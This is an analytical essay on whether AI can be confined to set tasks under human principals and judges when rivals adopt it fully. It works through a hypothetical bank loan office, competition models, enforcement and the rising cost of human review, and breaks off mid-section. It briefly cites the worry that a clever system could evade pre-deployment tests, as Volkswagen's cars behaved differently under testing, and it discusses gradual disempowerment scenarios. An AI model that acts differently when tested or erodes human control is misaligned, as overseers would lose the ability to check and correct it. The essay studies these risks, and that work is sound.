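# Can AI be kept to limited functions, with people in charge, when rivals adopt it fully?

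## What it means to confine AI and keep people in charge

Confining artificial intelligence (AI) means giving it set tasks, such as reading documents or flagging suspicious scans, while people choose the goals and make the final decisions. The usual objection is that a firm, official or individual who holds back will lose to competitors who do not. Whether such limits can last depends on how strong that pressure is, and on what "set tasks" and "final decisions" mean in practice, which is less obvious than it sounds.

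### The argument in The Age of AI

The chapter *AI and the Future* in *The Age of AI* (2021) names three options that people will face with each use of AI. They can confine it (limit it to set tasks), partner with it (decide jointly) or defer to it (let its decision stand). The book is by Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Daniel Huttenlocher, who was dean of the computing college at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They think deference fits a system that spots breast cancer in a mammogram earlier and more accurately than a person can. Partnership fits self-driving vehicles that work as airplane autopilots do today, and strict limits fit military uses. They expect some of these choices to change as AI improves and people find better ways of testing its results.

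*The Metamorphosis*, a 2019 essay in The Atlantic by the same three writers, listed among the ideas they had discussed a requirement for human involvement in high-stakes pattern recognition, such as reading X-rays. But two years later, they used medical images to argue for deferring to AI.

Kissinger and his co-authors doubt that people will make these choices freely. Advantages may go to whoever moves first, and competition could force the release of artificial general intelligence (a system able to learn and carry out a broad range of human tasks) before anyone has had time to assess the risks. Barring fundamental ethical or legal constraints, they ask, "what company would forgo" knowledge of an AI function that a rival has already used in new products? They also ask on what basis a bureaucrat, architect or investor would decline a tool that predicts outcomes with ease. They conclude that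 even plainly desirable limits will have to come from a whole society or from international agreement.

The authors also describe pressure to adopt AI that doesn't come from rivalry. They write that once AI does a task better than people do, leaving it out may come to look negligent. This would apply even to a hospital with no competitors nearby. Individuals and families in liberal countries may still opt out, but they would lose access to data, platforms and progress in fields from health care to finance. The authors consider it infeasible for a whole civilization to abstain.

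A rhetorical question is weak evidence, and this one makes an exception for ethical or legal constraints ("barring") without saying how often they already apply. Marc Rotenberg's *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope* (2021), a review in Issues in Science and Technology, accuses the book of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt. Rotenberg sees the claim of inevitability as a way of assuming an outcome that people could otherwise contest. He points to governments that have chosen to make AI fit human values, through the principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development set out in 2019 and the recommendation that UNESCO's members endorsed in 2021. These declarations do not show that any firm gave up a profitable use of AI. The charge of determinism applies directly to the Atlantic essay, which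 calls the AI revolution unstoppable, but less to the passage about rivals, which ends by calling for limits.

### Functions, principals and judges

Confining an AI requires giving it a discrete function, which is a task with a stated input, output and end point. For example, an AI that flags suspicious scans receives the images and lists those that need a second look, and its work ends when a radiologist has the list. "Improve the hospital's cancer care" is not a discrete function, because it has no clear end point.

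Kissinger and colleagues list three ways, as of 2021, that software can itself limit a system to a function. The code sets the range of possible actions, the objective function fixes the quantity that the system optimizes, and the system can process only the kinds of input that its designers planned for. A chess program may find strange strategies, but it does not move pawns backward. These constraints suit a chess program better than an office assistant that accepts any text. Kissinger and colleagues also expect people to give AI fewer exact instructions and more open-ended goals, and then to ask it how to proceed. An AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps and uses tools without approval of each step, takes instructions of this kind, and its task has an end point only if somebody specifies one.

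The two human roles that matter are the principal and the judge. The principal is the person or body that sets the goal, holds the authority and can withdraw the task. The judge is the person who evaluates the AI's output and decides whether it takes effect. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter to their landlord, reads the draft and sends it fills both roles.

In organizations, different people often fill the two roles, and one role can go unfilled. Suppose a manager tells the complaints department to answer customers with AI. She sets the target for response times and could end the practice at any time. She never reads the replies, and her staff send them unread. This office has a principal but no judge. If the manager says that people remain in charge, she is right only in the sense that they hold the authority, since no one examines the work. Most claims about human control are ambiguous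 in this way, so it helps to ask which role each one refers to.

A judge can also be present in name only. Rubber-stamping is approving AI output without examining it enough to find errors. A related weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. A person with automation bias may examine the output carefully and still accept it, so more time for each case might prevent rubber-stamping without reducing automation bias.

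Limits on AI also come in different kinds, and people who say they favor "limits" may want quite different things.

- A limit on where AI works shuts it out of a field or a type of case. A state might keep it out of the choice of military targets.
- A limit on when AI works ties it to a moment or a condition. An airline might let an automatic copilot fly in normal conditions and require it to yield to the human pilot in an emergency, or a hospital might let a doctor see the AI's reading only after she has written down her own.
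- A limit on how AI works governs what its output can do. Kissinger and colleagues propose one when they write that AI should take no irrevocable action without human supervision, monitoring or direct control. Proposals to build AI only as a tool belong here too.

Two common arrangements fall under the last heading. With a human in the loop, nothing takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Both terms are familiar from debates about autonomous weapons. If the person does nothing, because she is tired, away or busy with other cases, the decision is blocked under the first arrangement but goes through under the second. Under either one, she may not have examined the case.

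### A bank's loan office

A hypothetical bank that lends to households can adopt AI in four small steps. Its credit committee decides what kinds of risk to take, and a loan officer handles the applications.

At the start, the AI has one discrete function, extracting figures. It reads pay slips and bank statements and enters a monthly income of 4,200 dollars and debt payments of 1,500. The committee is fully the principal, and the officer is fully the judge. If a figure looks odd, she can check it against the pay slip, so the AI's errors are easy to find. She then works out for herself that debt takes about 36 percent of income, and decides what to make of it.

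Next the AI scores applicants, and it gives this one a 7 percent chance of default. The committee is still the principal and the officer still decides on the loan, but she can't check the 7 percent against any document in the file. The applicant will repay or default years from now, and neither result will prove the number wrong. The scores can be tested only in bulk, by checking, for example, whether about 70 of 1,000 borrowers with a score of 7 percent default. Even that test leaves out the people the bank turned away, since they never had a loan to repay. If anyone checks the scores, it is therefore a statistician and not the officer who decides on the loan. Scoring is still a support task, provided the officer weighs the number alongside what else she knows.

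In the third step the AI recommends. The officer's screen now shows "approve" or "decline", and nothing happens until she clicks. The bank still has a human in the loop, the committee is still the principal, and the officer is still formally the judge, but the AI now produces the judgment she was there to make. If she reads the file and sometimes disagrees, the bank and its software are partners, but if she just clicks through, the AI decides and her approval is a formality. The bank's procedures would be the same in both cases.

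In the final step, the AI decides, and letters go out at five o'clock unless the officer objects. This puts her on the loop. With 200 applications in an eight-hour day, she would have less than two and a half minutes for each, so she opens only the few that catch her eye. The committee is as much the principal as before, since it can still switch the system off. But the officer judges only the files she opens, and nobody judges the rest. The legal definition of an automated decision matters a good deal at this step, and definitions differ.

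Formally, the support role ends between the third step and the fourth, when output begins to take effect without approval. In practice, it can end during the third step, with no identifiable date, when the officer stops reading the output before approving it. A rule based on the formal boundary will miss this, and detecting it requires measuring the officer's attention.

Losing a human judge of loan decisions also matters to people outside the bank. *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, which Kissinger and his co-authors published in The Wall Street Journal, names loans among the fields where biased data can yield biased outcomes. In the book, Kissinger and colleagues mention decisions about car and home loans that no single human can explain, and say such decisions may feel Kafkaesque. Rotenberg reads them as telling people to accept an unexplained denial of credit. That seems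 too harsh, at least for this passage, which describes a harm, though it offers the refused applicant no remedy.

### Questions of fact and questions of judgment

A bank could decide how far along these steps to go by sorting the questions involved. In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), the computer security writer Bruce Schneier distinguishes decisions about facts from decisions that call for judgment. Whether a tumor is cancerous is a question of fact, and a patient should want whichever reader, human or machine, is more accurate. What justice requires, or what immigration policy a country should have, has no single right answer because the answer depends on what people value. Schneier expects machines to help even with these questions, perhaps by applying rules that people set and sending the hard cases back to them.

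For factual tasks, he expects the partnership between people and AI to be temporary, and he uses chess to show why. The best human players were stronger than any computer until the 1990s, when the computer Deep Blue won. For some years after that, a good player with a good computer could beat either one alone. Now the best computer wins on its own. Chess favors this argument because its rules settle who has won, while a loan office has no rules that settle whether a decision was right.

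The distinction works well at first when applied to the bank. The income on a pay slip is a fact, and whether the bank ought to lend to people who may struggle to repay is a matter of judgment. The score falls between the two, because it looks like a fact but depends on a value choice. Before anyone can train a system to predict default, someone must define it. A seasonal worker who falls behind every winter and catches up every spring may score well if default means a payment 90 days late, but badly if it means any payment 30 days late. Both scores may be accurate, but they predict different outcomes, and the choice between them depends on whom the bank wants to serve and how much irregular repayment it will accept.

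Turning the score into a recommendation requires another choice, which is where to set the cutoff. Say the bank earns 2,000 dollars on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 18,000 on one that fails. With a probability of default *p*, lending pays on average when (1 − *p*) × 2,000 is greater than *p* × 18,000, or when *p* is below 10 percent. An applicant with a 7 percent risk gets the loan. Now suppose the committee also counts 20,000 dollars of harm to a borrower who defaults. That harm is an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the chooser. The loss side rises to 38,000, the cutoff drops to 5 percent, and the bank refuses the same applicant, though no fact about her has changed. If the committee never discussed the cutoff and kept the software supplier's default setting, then the supplier made the value choice, even though the committee kept all the authority of a principal.

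Readers of Schneier's essay raised similar doubts in the comments. One supposed that self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. That would be a factual comparison, and a society could still reasonably find deaths caused by machines less acceptable. Another, Keith Douglas, asked on what basis certain decisions should be kept for people. If the reason is that people make them better, it no longer holds once a system outperforms them, as happened with chess at grandmaster level. It would still hold if the reason is that people have the right to decide. Schneier's examples of justice and immigration seem to depend on that right, but his essay does not separate the two reasons, and a bank that wants its limit to last would need to know which one it is relying on.

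### Four conditions for a lasting limit

A limit on AI can last only if people can define it, the person in charge is able to judge, the limit holds when rivals adopt AI without limits, and others can detect breaches.

A line is definable if two honest people would apply it the same way to the same case. "The AI may extract figures but not score applicants" comes close to meeting this test, but "The AI may support the officer but not replace her" does not, because the second and third steps in the loan office differ so little.

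To judge the system's output, the officer needs time, some information that does not come from the system, enough skill to notice an error, and the authority to refuse without penalty. Kissinger and colleagues point out that developers can examine a machine-learning system's results, but the system provides no explanation in human terms of what it has learned, so people have to work backward from the output. More staff would not remove this difficulty.

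A bank that keeps its officers reading every file has adopted a unilateral limit, which binds it but not its rivals. If a bank does better with full adoption whatever the other banks do, full adoption is a dominant strategy, and the bank that limits itself is worse off. A binding rule would hold every competitor in the jurisdiction to the same limit, with penalties for breach. The rule would not apply abroad, so *The Age of AI* also looks to international agreement. The book warns that international restrictions imposed too early may stifle the technology or give states a reason to hide what they have, while restrictions imposed too late may come after the damage is done.

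Breaches would be hard to detect, because an inspector who visits the loan office will find an officer, a screen and a log of clicks whether or not anyone is reading the files. Kissinger and colleagues expect verification between states to be hard to design too, because AI is opaque and spreads easily. In their book they suggest that societies could permit an AI system only after its makers have shown in tests that it is reliable. Rotenberg replies that a clever system can evade such a scheme, and he cites two precedents from ordinary software. Volkswagen's cars complied with emissions rules only in testing mode, and Uber used data from its own app to avoid the authorities.

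## What models of competition predict about restraint

Kissinger and his co-authors asked what company would forgo a profitable use of AI that a rival already has. Several researchers have since modeled versions of that question mathematically. Building a model requires them to state who gains, who loses and what each firm knows, although the model can't prove how firms will behave. The models give different answers because their assumptions on these points differ.

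### Firms that lay off each other's customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves on wages, but the worker then spends less, and most of the lost sales are an externality that falls on the firm's rivals.

The model has *N* identical firms in one sector, and each firm chooses what share *a* of its tasks to give to AI. Each automated task saves the firm *s* but reduces the sector's total sales by *l*. The firms split those sales equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only *l/N* in sales. Firms hand over the easiest tasks first, so each further task costs more to hand over than the one before. This cost, called friction, is *k* × *a*.

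A firm keeps automating as long as automating the next task is profitable. That task brings in *s* and costs the firm *l/N* in its own lost sales plus *ka* in friction, where *a* is the amount of automation so far. The firm therefore stops at *a* = (*s* − *l/N*)/*k*. If all *N* firms decided together, they would count the whole loss *l* and stop at (*s* − *l*)/*k*.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with a wage of 1 and an AI that does the same task for 0.30, which makes *s* 0.7. A displaced worker recovers 30 percent of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, and workers spend half of their income on the sector's goods, so *l* is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. With *k* at 1, the joint optimum is to automate 35 percent of tasks. A monopolist would also choose 35 percent, because it has no rivals to bear part of the loss. Two competing firms would each automate 52.5 percent, and ten would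 each automate 66.5 percent. As the number of firms grows, the share approaches 70 percent, twice the joint optimum.

The change in a firm's profit per task is *s* × *a* − *l* × (the average share automated by all firms) − *ka*²/2. For one firm out of ten, this gives the following results, compared with a sector that uses no AI:

| | Nine rivals automate 35% | Nine rivals automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
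| The firm automates 35% | +0.061 | −0.038 |
| The firm automates 66.5% | +0.111 | +0.012 |

In both columns, the firm earns about 0.05 more by automating 66.5 percent, so that is its better choice whatever its rivals do. A firm that holds back alone is worse off than it would be without AI, because its rivals' layoffs hurt it and it forgoes nearly half of the wage savings. Yet when all ten firms automate 66.5 percent, each gains only 0.012, about a fifth of what it would have gained if all had held back.

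If the ten managers promised each other to stop at 35 percent, and all believed the promise, they would be in the left-hand column, where a firm earns 0.061 by keeping its word and 0.111 by breaking it. A non-binding agreement therefore fails even if the managers all understand the problem and trust each other. An enforceable contract would require firms to know how far each rival had automated, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think firms could not verify this. An alliance of some of the firms would help only partly. Five of the ten acting together would stop at 52.5 percent, because they would ignore the half of the damage that falls on the other five.

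A tax of *l*(1 − 1/*N*) on each automated task works because it charges the firm for the loss that its rivals would otherwise bear. With ten firms, the tax is 0.315. Automating another task still saves the firm 0.7, but it now pays 0.315 in tax and loses 0.035 in sales, which leaves 0.35 to cover friction. The firm therefore stops automating at 35 percent of tasks, whatever its rivals do. A tax authority can demand payroll records and audit purchases, which rivals can't do to each other. A tax on profits or a universal basic income would not change the firm's choice in this model, since neither affects the gain from automating another task. The tax would be too low if AI produced more per task than people do, because firms would then also automate to take sales from each other.

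The size of the effect depends on the generous assumption that workers spend half of their income on their own industry's products, which few people do. If bank employees spent 2 percent of their income on banking, *l* would be 0.014, and ten banks would automate 69.9 percent of tasks if each decided alone and 68.6 percent if they decided together. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a single-sector model understates the problem, because layoffs in one sector reduce spending in all the others. That is plausible, but if they are right, an agreement among banks would achieve little, and the tax would have to cover the whole economy.

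The result also reverses if displaced workers find better-paid jobs. Automation would then create demand, and competing firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. They concede that AI has not yet displaced enough workers for the predicted fall in profits to show.

### A disaster that ends everyone's profits

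A firm that lays off its workers bears only a fraction of the resulting loss in sales. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead study a harm that would hit every firm in full. They wrote the paper in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

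At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* below 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. If that firm is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow the further the firm is above it. Unless a disaster strikes, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

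Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with pacing, in which both firms advance along the threshold at speed *g*. Pacing costs each firm (1 − *g*)(α − β) in growth. A firm that slows down while its rival races on gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because it gets no relief from its rival. Fudenberg and Koh express the danger of racing as a single number, the effective hazard, which is the constant risk of disaster that would make a race worth the same as the actual, changing risk does. An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither firm can improve on by changing its own plan alone. The two costs of slowing down divide the possibilities into three regions:

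- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium. Two firms that start level at the threshold won't pace forever, because either one can do better by racing, whatever the other does.
- If it lies between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. A firm in the lead would slow down for a while even if it knew that its rival would keep racing.

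In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which is in the middle region. If two firms start level at the threshold, both prefer pacing together, which is worth 0.40 to each relative to its current rate of profit, to racing together, which is worth 0.345. But a firm with a small lead over a rival that will race no matter what gets 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up and 0.3448, about 1.5 percent more, if it races immediately. In this region, whether a firm does better by pacing or racing depends on what it expects its rival to do.

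Restraint can survive in the disaster model but not in the layoff model, for two reasons. First, a disaster ends the restrained firm's own profits along with its rival's, so each firm has a selfish reason to prevent it. In the layoff model with ten firms, each firm bears only a tenth of the lost sales its layoffs cause. Second, firms in the disaster model can respond to each other, while firms in the layoff model choose once, at the same time. A firm that can respond can go slowly as long as its rival does and race if the rival speeds up, so breaking away gains only a short advantage. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that repeated play would change much in the layoff model, since automation is hard to undo and hard for rivals to see. They do not derive this from the model, and it is less convincing for two or three large firms that publish their headcounts.

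A firm can respond to its rival only if it knows what the rival has done. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm builds a new model internally and when it deploys the model and its rival can see it. During the delay, a firm can race unseen and build a lead that its rival cannot undo. Pacing fails with any delay when the effective hazard is low, survives only if the delay is short enough in the middle region, and survives any delay when the effective hazard is high. In the example above, if the risk is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, the longest delay that pacing survives is about 0.6 units of time, where one unit is the time a racing firm takes to raise its capability by 1. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators track their internal research.

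These results assume that both firms know the risk and agree on it. If one firm believes the hazard is low, it will race even if the hazard is high. The model also covers only two firms, and it does not predict restraint from every starting point. When safety is far behind, the leading firm keeps racing.

Most decisions about confining AI resemble the layoff model more closely. A bank that stops reading loan files may harm its applicants and itself, but it will rarely put its rivals out of business. Harm to itself gives the bank a reason to keep its loan officers even without an agreement with its rivals, but harm to applicants doesn't give banks the shared interest that makes pacing possible.

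### What it helps to know about a rival

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), more openness about capabilities makes restraint harder. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and it chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

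A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is at its maximum of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety *S* a little, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit of safety given up, and winning instead of losing is worth *S* × *e*. But lower safety also adds risk in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *S* = μ/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1.

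In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two teams that don't know either team's capability choose full safety, with no risk of disaster, when enmity (*e*) is 1 and the importance of capability relative to risk-taking (μ) is 2. At the same settings, the risk rises to 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 percent if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak cuts corners to make up for it, and a leader that sees a close second cuts corners to stay ahead. The model is always safest when teams know no one's capability, but when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

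The results differ from Fudenberg and Koh's because the two models make different assumptions about what competitors learn and whether they can respond to it. In the 2013 model, a team learns how strong its rivals are and chooses its safety level once, with no chance to respond before the race ends. It can use the information only to judge how much risk it needs to take to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn how fast a rival has been moving while they still have time to respond, so the prospect of a response can keep both firms at a safe speed.

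The same distinction would matter to a bank. A bank that hears only that a competitor has better software may be tempted to drop human review to keep up. If banks could quickly find out that one of them had dropped review, and could then do the same, each would have less to gain from going first. Armstrong and colleagues allow for agreements between teams, but note that secrecy can hinder the trust such agreements need.

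### When a binding rule holds

If firms can't restrain themselves, a state can impose a rule with penalties. A firm that weighs only money will obey the rule when the chance of detection times the penalty is greater than the gain from a breach. Suppose that breaking a limit on AI is worth 1 million dollars and that inspectors catch one breach in ten. A penalty of 5 million costs the firm an average of 500,000 dollars per breach, so breaking the rule still pays. The penalty must exceed 10 million to deter the firm. If inspectors catch only one breach in a hundred, it must exceed 100 million, and a firm with fewer assets than that could go bankrupt instead of paying.

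Better detection therefore allows smaller penalties. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, any penalty over 2 million is enough. The detection rate depends on what the rule requires. A rule that requires real human judgment needs higher penalties than one that requires only a signature, because a log of clicks doesn't show whether anyone read the file. Managers also don't weigh only averages. Some may obey a weakly enforced rule because they fear a public scandal, and those who plan to leave before the next inspection may ignore a strict one.

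The condition fails for a rival outside the jurisdiction because it faces no chance of detection and no penalty. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a tax in one country could push automation abroad. They suggest multilateral coordination or a border charge like those used in carbon policy. But a border charge would again depend on detection, because customs officials would need to know how a foreign firm had produced its service.

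A rule that limits automation can benefit the firms that obey it even when it doesn't bind their foreign rivals. Suppose that six of the ten firms in the layoff model must stop at 35 percent, while the other four, which are foreign, automate 66.5 percent. Each of the six gains 0.017 per task, which is well below the 0.078 that each foreign firm gains but slightly more than the 0.012 it would gain with no rule. If the rule covered only five firms, those five would do worse than with no rule. The calculation assumes that the foreign firms can't use their lower costs to take customers. If they can, the rule must cover more of the market to benefit the firms that obey it.

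### What the equations leave out

None of these models includes a variable for who makes the final decision. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model counts the tasks that move from people to machines, and Fudenberg and Koh measure how fast AI develops. A bank could automate 60 percent of its tasks and still have a loan officer decide every application. Another bank could automate only the decision and leave the rest to its staff. The second bank would count as more restrained in the layoff model, even though no person there judges a loan. Two AI companies could also develop their models at a safe pace while their customers handed more and more decisions to AI.

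The logic of the layoff model would apply to human review if each firm kept the savings from dropping it while most of the harm fell on competitors. Harm to applicants would also call for a rule, but not because of competition, since even a monopolist could ignore that harm. A model of decision authority would need to include the cost of human review, which neither paper estimates.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

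In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) do consider who makes decisions, and they extend the argument from firms to whole societies. They argue, without a formal model, that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the premise that the economy, culture and states now give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will continue to. People keep these systems this way by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems depend on human labor and thought. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. States that needed taxpayers, soldiers and skilled workers had a reason to educate them and give them political rights.

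Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI takes over human work, people lose both kinds of influence. Workers who earn less have less to spend, strikes lose their force, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens. Where a system already rewards harmful behavior, they add, AI may collect those rewards more effectively than people do. They also expect trouble in one system to spread to the others, as companies that profit from replacing people use the money to influence laws and public opinion. They conclude that people might become unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the milder version, people stay prosperous but lose their say, and in the severe version, they can no longer afford basic necessities.

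Kulveit and colleagues write that companies with strict human oversight would probably fall behind companies that cede substantial control to AI. They support this with general works on AI in business, but do not compare firms that kept oversight with firms that dropped it. The formal models suggest that the claim holds only under some conditions.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedbacks that make things worse. He accuses them of technological determinism and says they show a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks conflict and organized resistance would change its course. This criticism is only partly fair, since Kulveit and colleagues do expect people to use the state and culture to defend their economic power. But they also expect companies to use their growing wealth to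 win over both. Neither paper shows whether the companies or the resistance would win.

Jedlička also points out that beliefs about AI can change what happens. He cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. The belief that restraint is hopeless could cause restraint to fail in the same way. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, a firm that expects a race has good reason to start one, even though both firms would earn more by pacing.

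*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, guesses that such outcomes are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since people can be selfish and incompetent, and an AI that shared human goals might serve them better than they do themselves. This objection is weaker if people have a right to decide, even if they decide badly. The essay also asks whether societies could deal with the problems as they emerge. They might, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, the longer people waited, the less power they would have to do so.

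Self-interest is another reason to expect some people to stay in control. Shareholders and ministers want to keep their power, and they can try to do so without coordinating with anyone. A shareholder could let AI run a company and still decide who gets the profits, so she would remain its principal even after people stopped judging its decisions. Everyone else could still lose their influence, and her own authority might become a formality. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although he no longer decides how much anyone pays. But British kings lost much of that power through civil war and revolution, so this is a poor example of authority slipping away unnoticed.

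How much rivalry threatens human control also depends on whether keeping people in charge is a one-time or an ongoing burden. Two equally strong companies might each tell their AI to make the company as powerful as possible, with the second adding that people must stay in charge. If meeting that condition takes one month of extra safety work, the second company starts a month behind and can then keep pace. If people have to review every decision, it loses time or money on each one, and the gap keeps growing unless the reviews save at least as much by preventing errors.

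## Why a human decision-maker costs more as AI improves

When people review every decision, the delay matters more as the AI gets faster. Engineers call this effect Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the parts that stay slow take up a growing share of the total time.

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, including 10 hours of human review. If AI makes the other 90 hours of work 100 times faster, that work takes 0.9 hours and the whole job takes 10.9 hours, about 9.2 times faster than before. If AI also does the review 100 times faster, the job takes one hour.

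| Speed-up from AI | Hours with human review | Hours with automated review | Human review as a share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 55 | 50 | 18% |
| 10 times | 19 | 10 | 53% |
| 100 times | 10.9 | 1 | 92% |
| 1,000 times | 10.09 | 0.1 | 99% |

The review takes 10 hours in every row. In the first row, a firm that keeps its reviewers takes 10 percent longer than a rival that doesn't. In the last row, the firm takes about 100 times as long as the rival, and further progress in AI can never make it more than ten times as fast as it was at the start. The rival's relative advantage grows without limit, but its lead never exceeds 10 hours, so the effect on the firm depends on whether its customers mind waiting until the next day for something the rival could deliver in six minutes.

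In some markets, the delay caused by human oversight matters a great deal. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes, even a much faster program can't make decisions more than twice as fast as it does now, and its competitors will get to every trade first.

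A bank with too many loan files can hire more officers, which clears the backlog but doesn't shorten the time one officer needs for one file. Hiring also adds wages, and the same arithmetic applies to money. Suppose processing a loan costs 100 dollars, including 10 for an officer's review. If AI cuts every other cost a hundredfold, the total falls to 10.90 dollars with the officer, or 1 dollar if AI also does the review at a hundredth of the cost. The officer's review is then nearly all of the cost of processing. Still, the 9.90 dollar difference is small next to the 2,000 dollars that the bank in the earlier example earns on a repaid loan.

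### Paying people to look for rare errors

Amdahl's law treats the review as a fixed amount of work, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations at the Wharton School, argued in 2025 that careful review becomes more expensive as AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that reviewers have to spend effort checking output that is almost always correct, so the pay needed to keep them attentive rises sharply as errors become rare.

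An employer can't see whether a reviewer paid attention, only whether the final answer was right, and if the AI is good, a reviewer who approves everything unread will nearly always be right. Suppose that checking a file properly takes a loan officer effort that she values at 1 dollar, and that a proper check finds any error. The bank pays her a bonus for each file that turns out to be correct. If the AI is wrong in 10 percent of files, she loses the bonus one time in ten when she skips the check, so a bonus of 10 dollars just makes checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong in 1 percent of files, the bonus has to be 100 dollars, and at 0.1 percent, 1,000 dollars. The bank pays this bonus on every file, because an officer who checks gets every file right.

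If each missed error costs the bank 18,000 dollars, checking saves it an average of 1,800 dollars per file when the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, 180 at 1 percent and 18 at 0.1 percent. The bank will pay for checking in the first two cases but not in the third, where it would have to spend 1,000 dollars to save 18, even though the check would still be worth 18 times the effort it takes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the paradox as weakening a key restraint on automation.

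Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. If *p* is the AI's error rate and pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the expected payment must be at least *C*/*p*, where *C* is a constant that depends on how much effort the employer wants. Under more elaborate schemes, such as a large bonus for a nearly perfect record, pay must still rise as the AI improves, but for a worker who doesn't mind risk the minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p*. When the error rate falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, the first minimum rises a hundredfold and the second only threefold. The paradox may therefore be much milder under these schemes than under proportional pay. Ordinary spot checks don't remove it, because the AI will also have been right about most of the files the bank inspects.

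The proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero and that reviewers care only about money and effort. If the bank could fine the officer 1,000 dollars for every missed error, a modest wage would be enough, but few employees would accept such a contract. Many people also check their work because they take pride in it or fear for their jobs. Wharton's summary says that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That is plausible, but it should be tested with experiments rather than a model.

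Yin and colleagues propose planting errors as a remedy. If the bank puts a deliberately wrong recommendation into 5 percent of the files and pays the officer 20 dollars for each one she corrects, checking earns her an average of 1 dollar per file, however rarely the AI itself errs. The bank's cost then stays at about 1 dollar per file, plus the time officers spend on the planted cases. For this to work, the bank must know the right answer in advance, and the planted errors must resemble real ones, or officers will learn to spot the planted errors and miss the rest. Planting a wrong answer to whether the bank ought to lend to a seasonal worker is much harder than planting an error as simple as a misread pay slip.

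According to Wharton, a bank that doesn't want to pay for attention can instead delay adopting the better AI, rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. Wharton also recommends systems that are predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others, so that people know where to look. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found support for this in a fact-checking experiment. The best policy let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and gave the uncertain ones to people. Showing those people the AI's predictions as well added negligible benefit. Such a policy keeps a human judge for the hard cases at a much lower cost, but nobody checks the cases in which the AI is confident and wrong.

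### Jobs and skills that change with the AI

Firms can also give up on careful work by redesigning the job. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a worker who can put in high or low effort. High effort always produces good output, while low effort does so only some of the time. The paper assumes that AI makes careless work easier by more than it does careful work, since a passable draft now takes seconds but making sure it is right still takes an hour.

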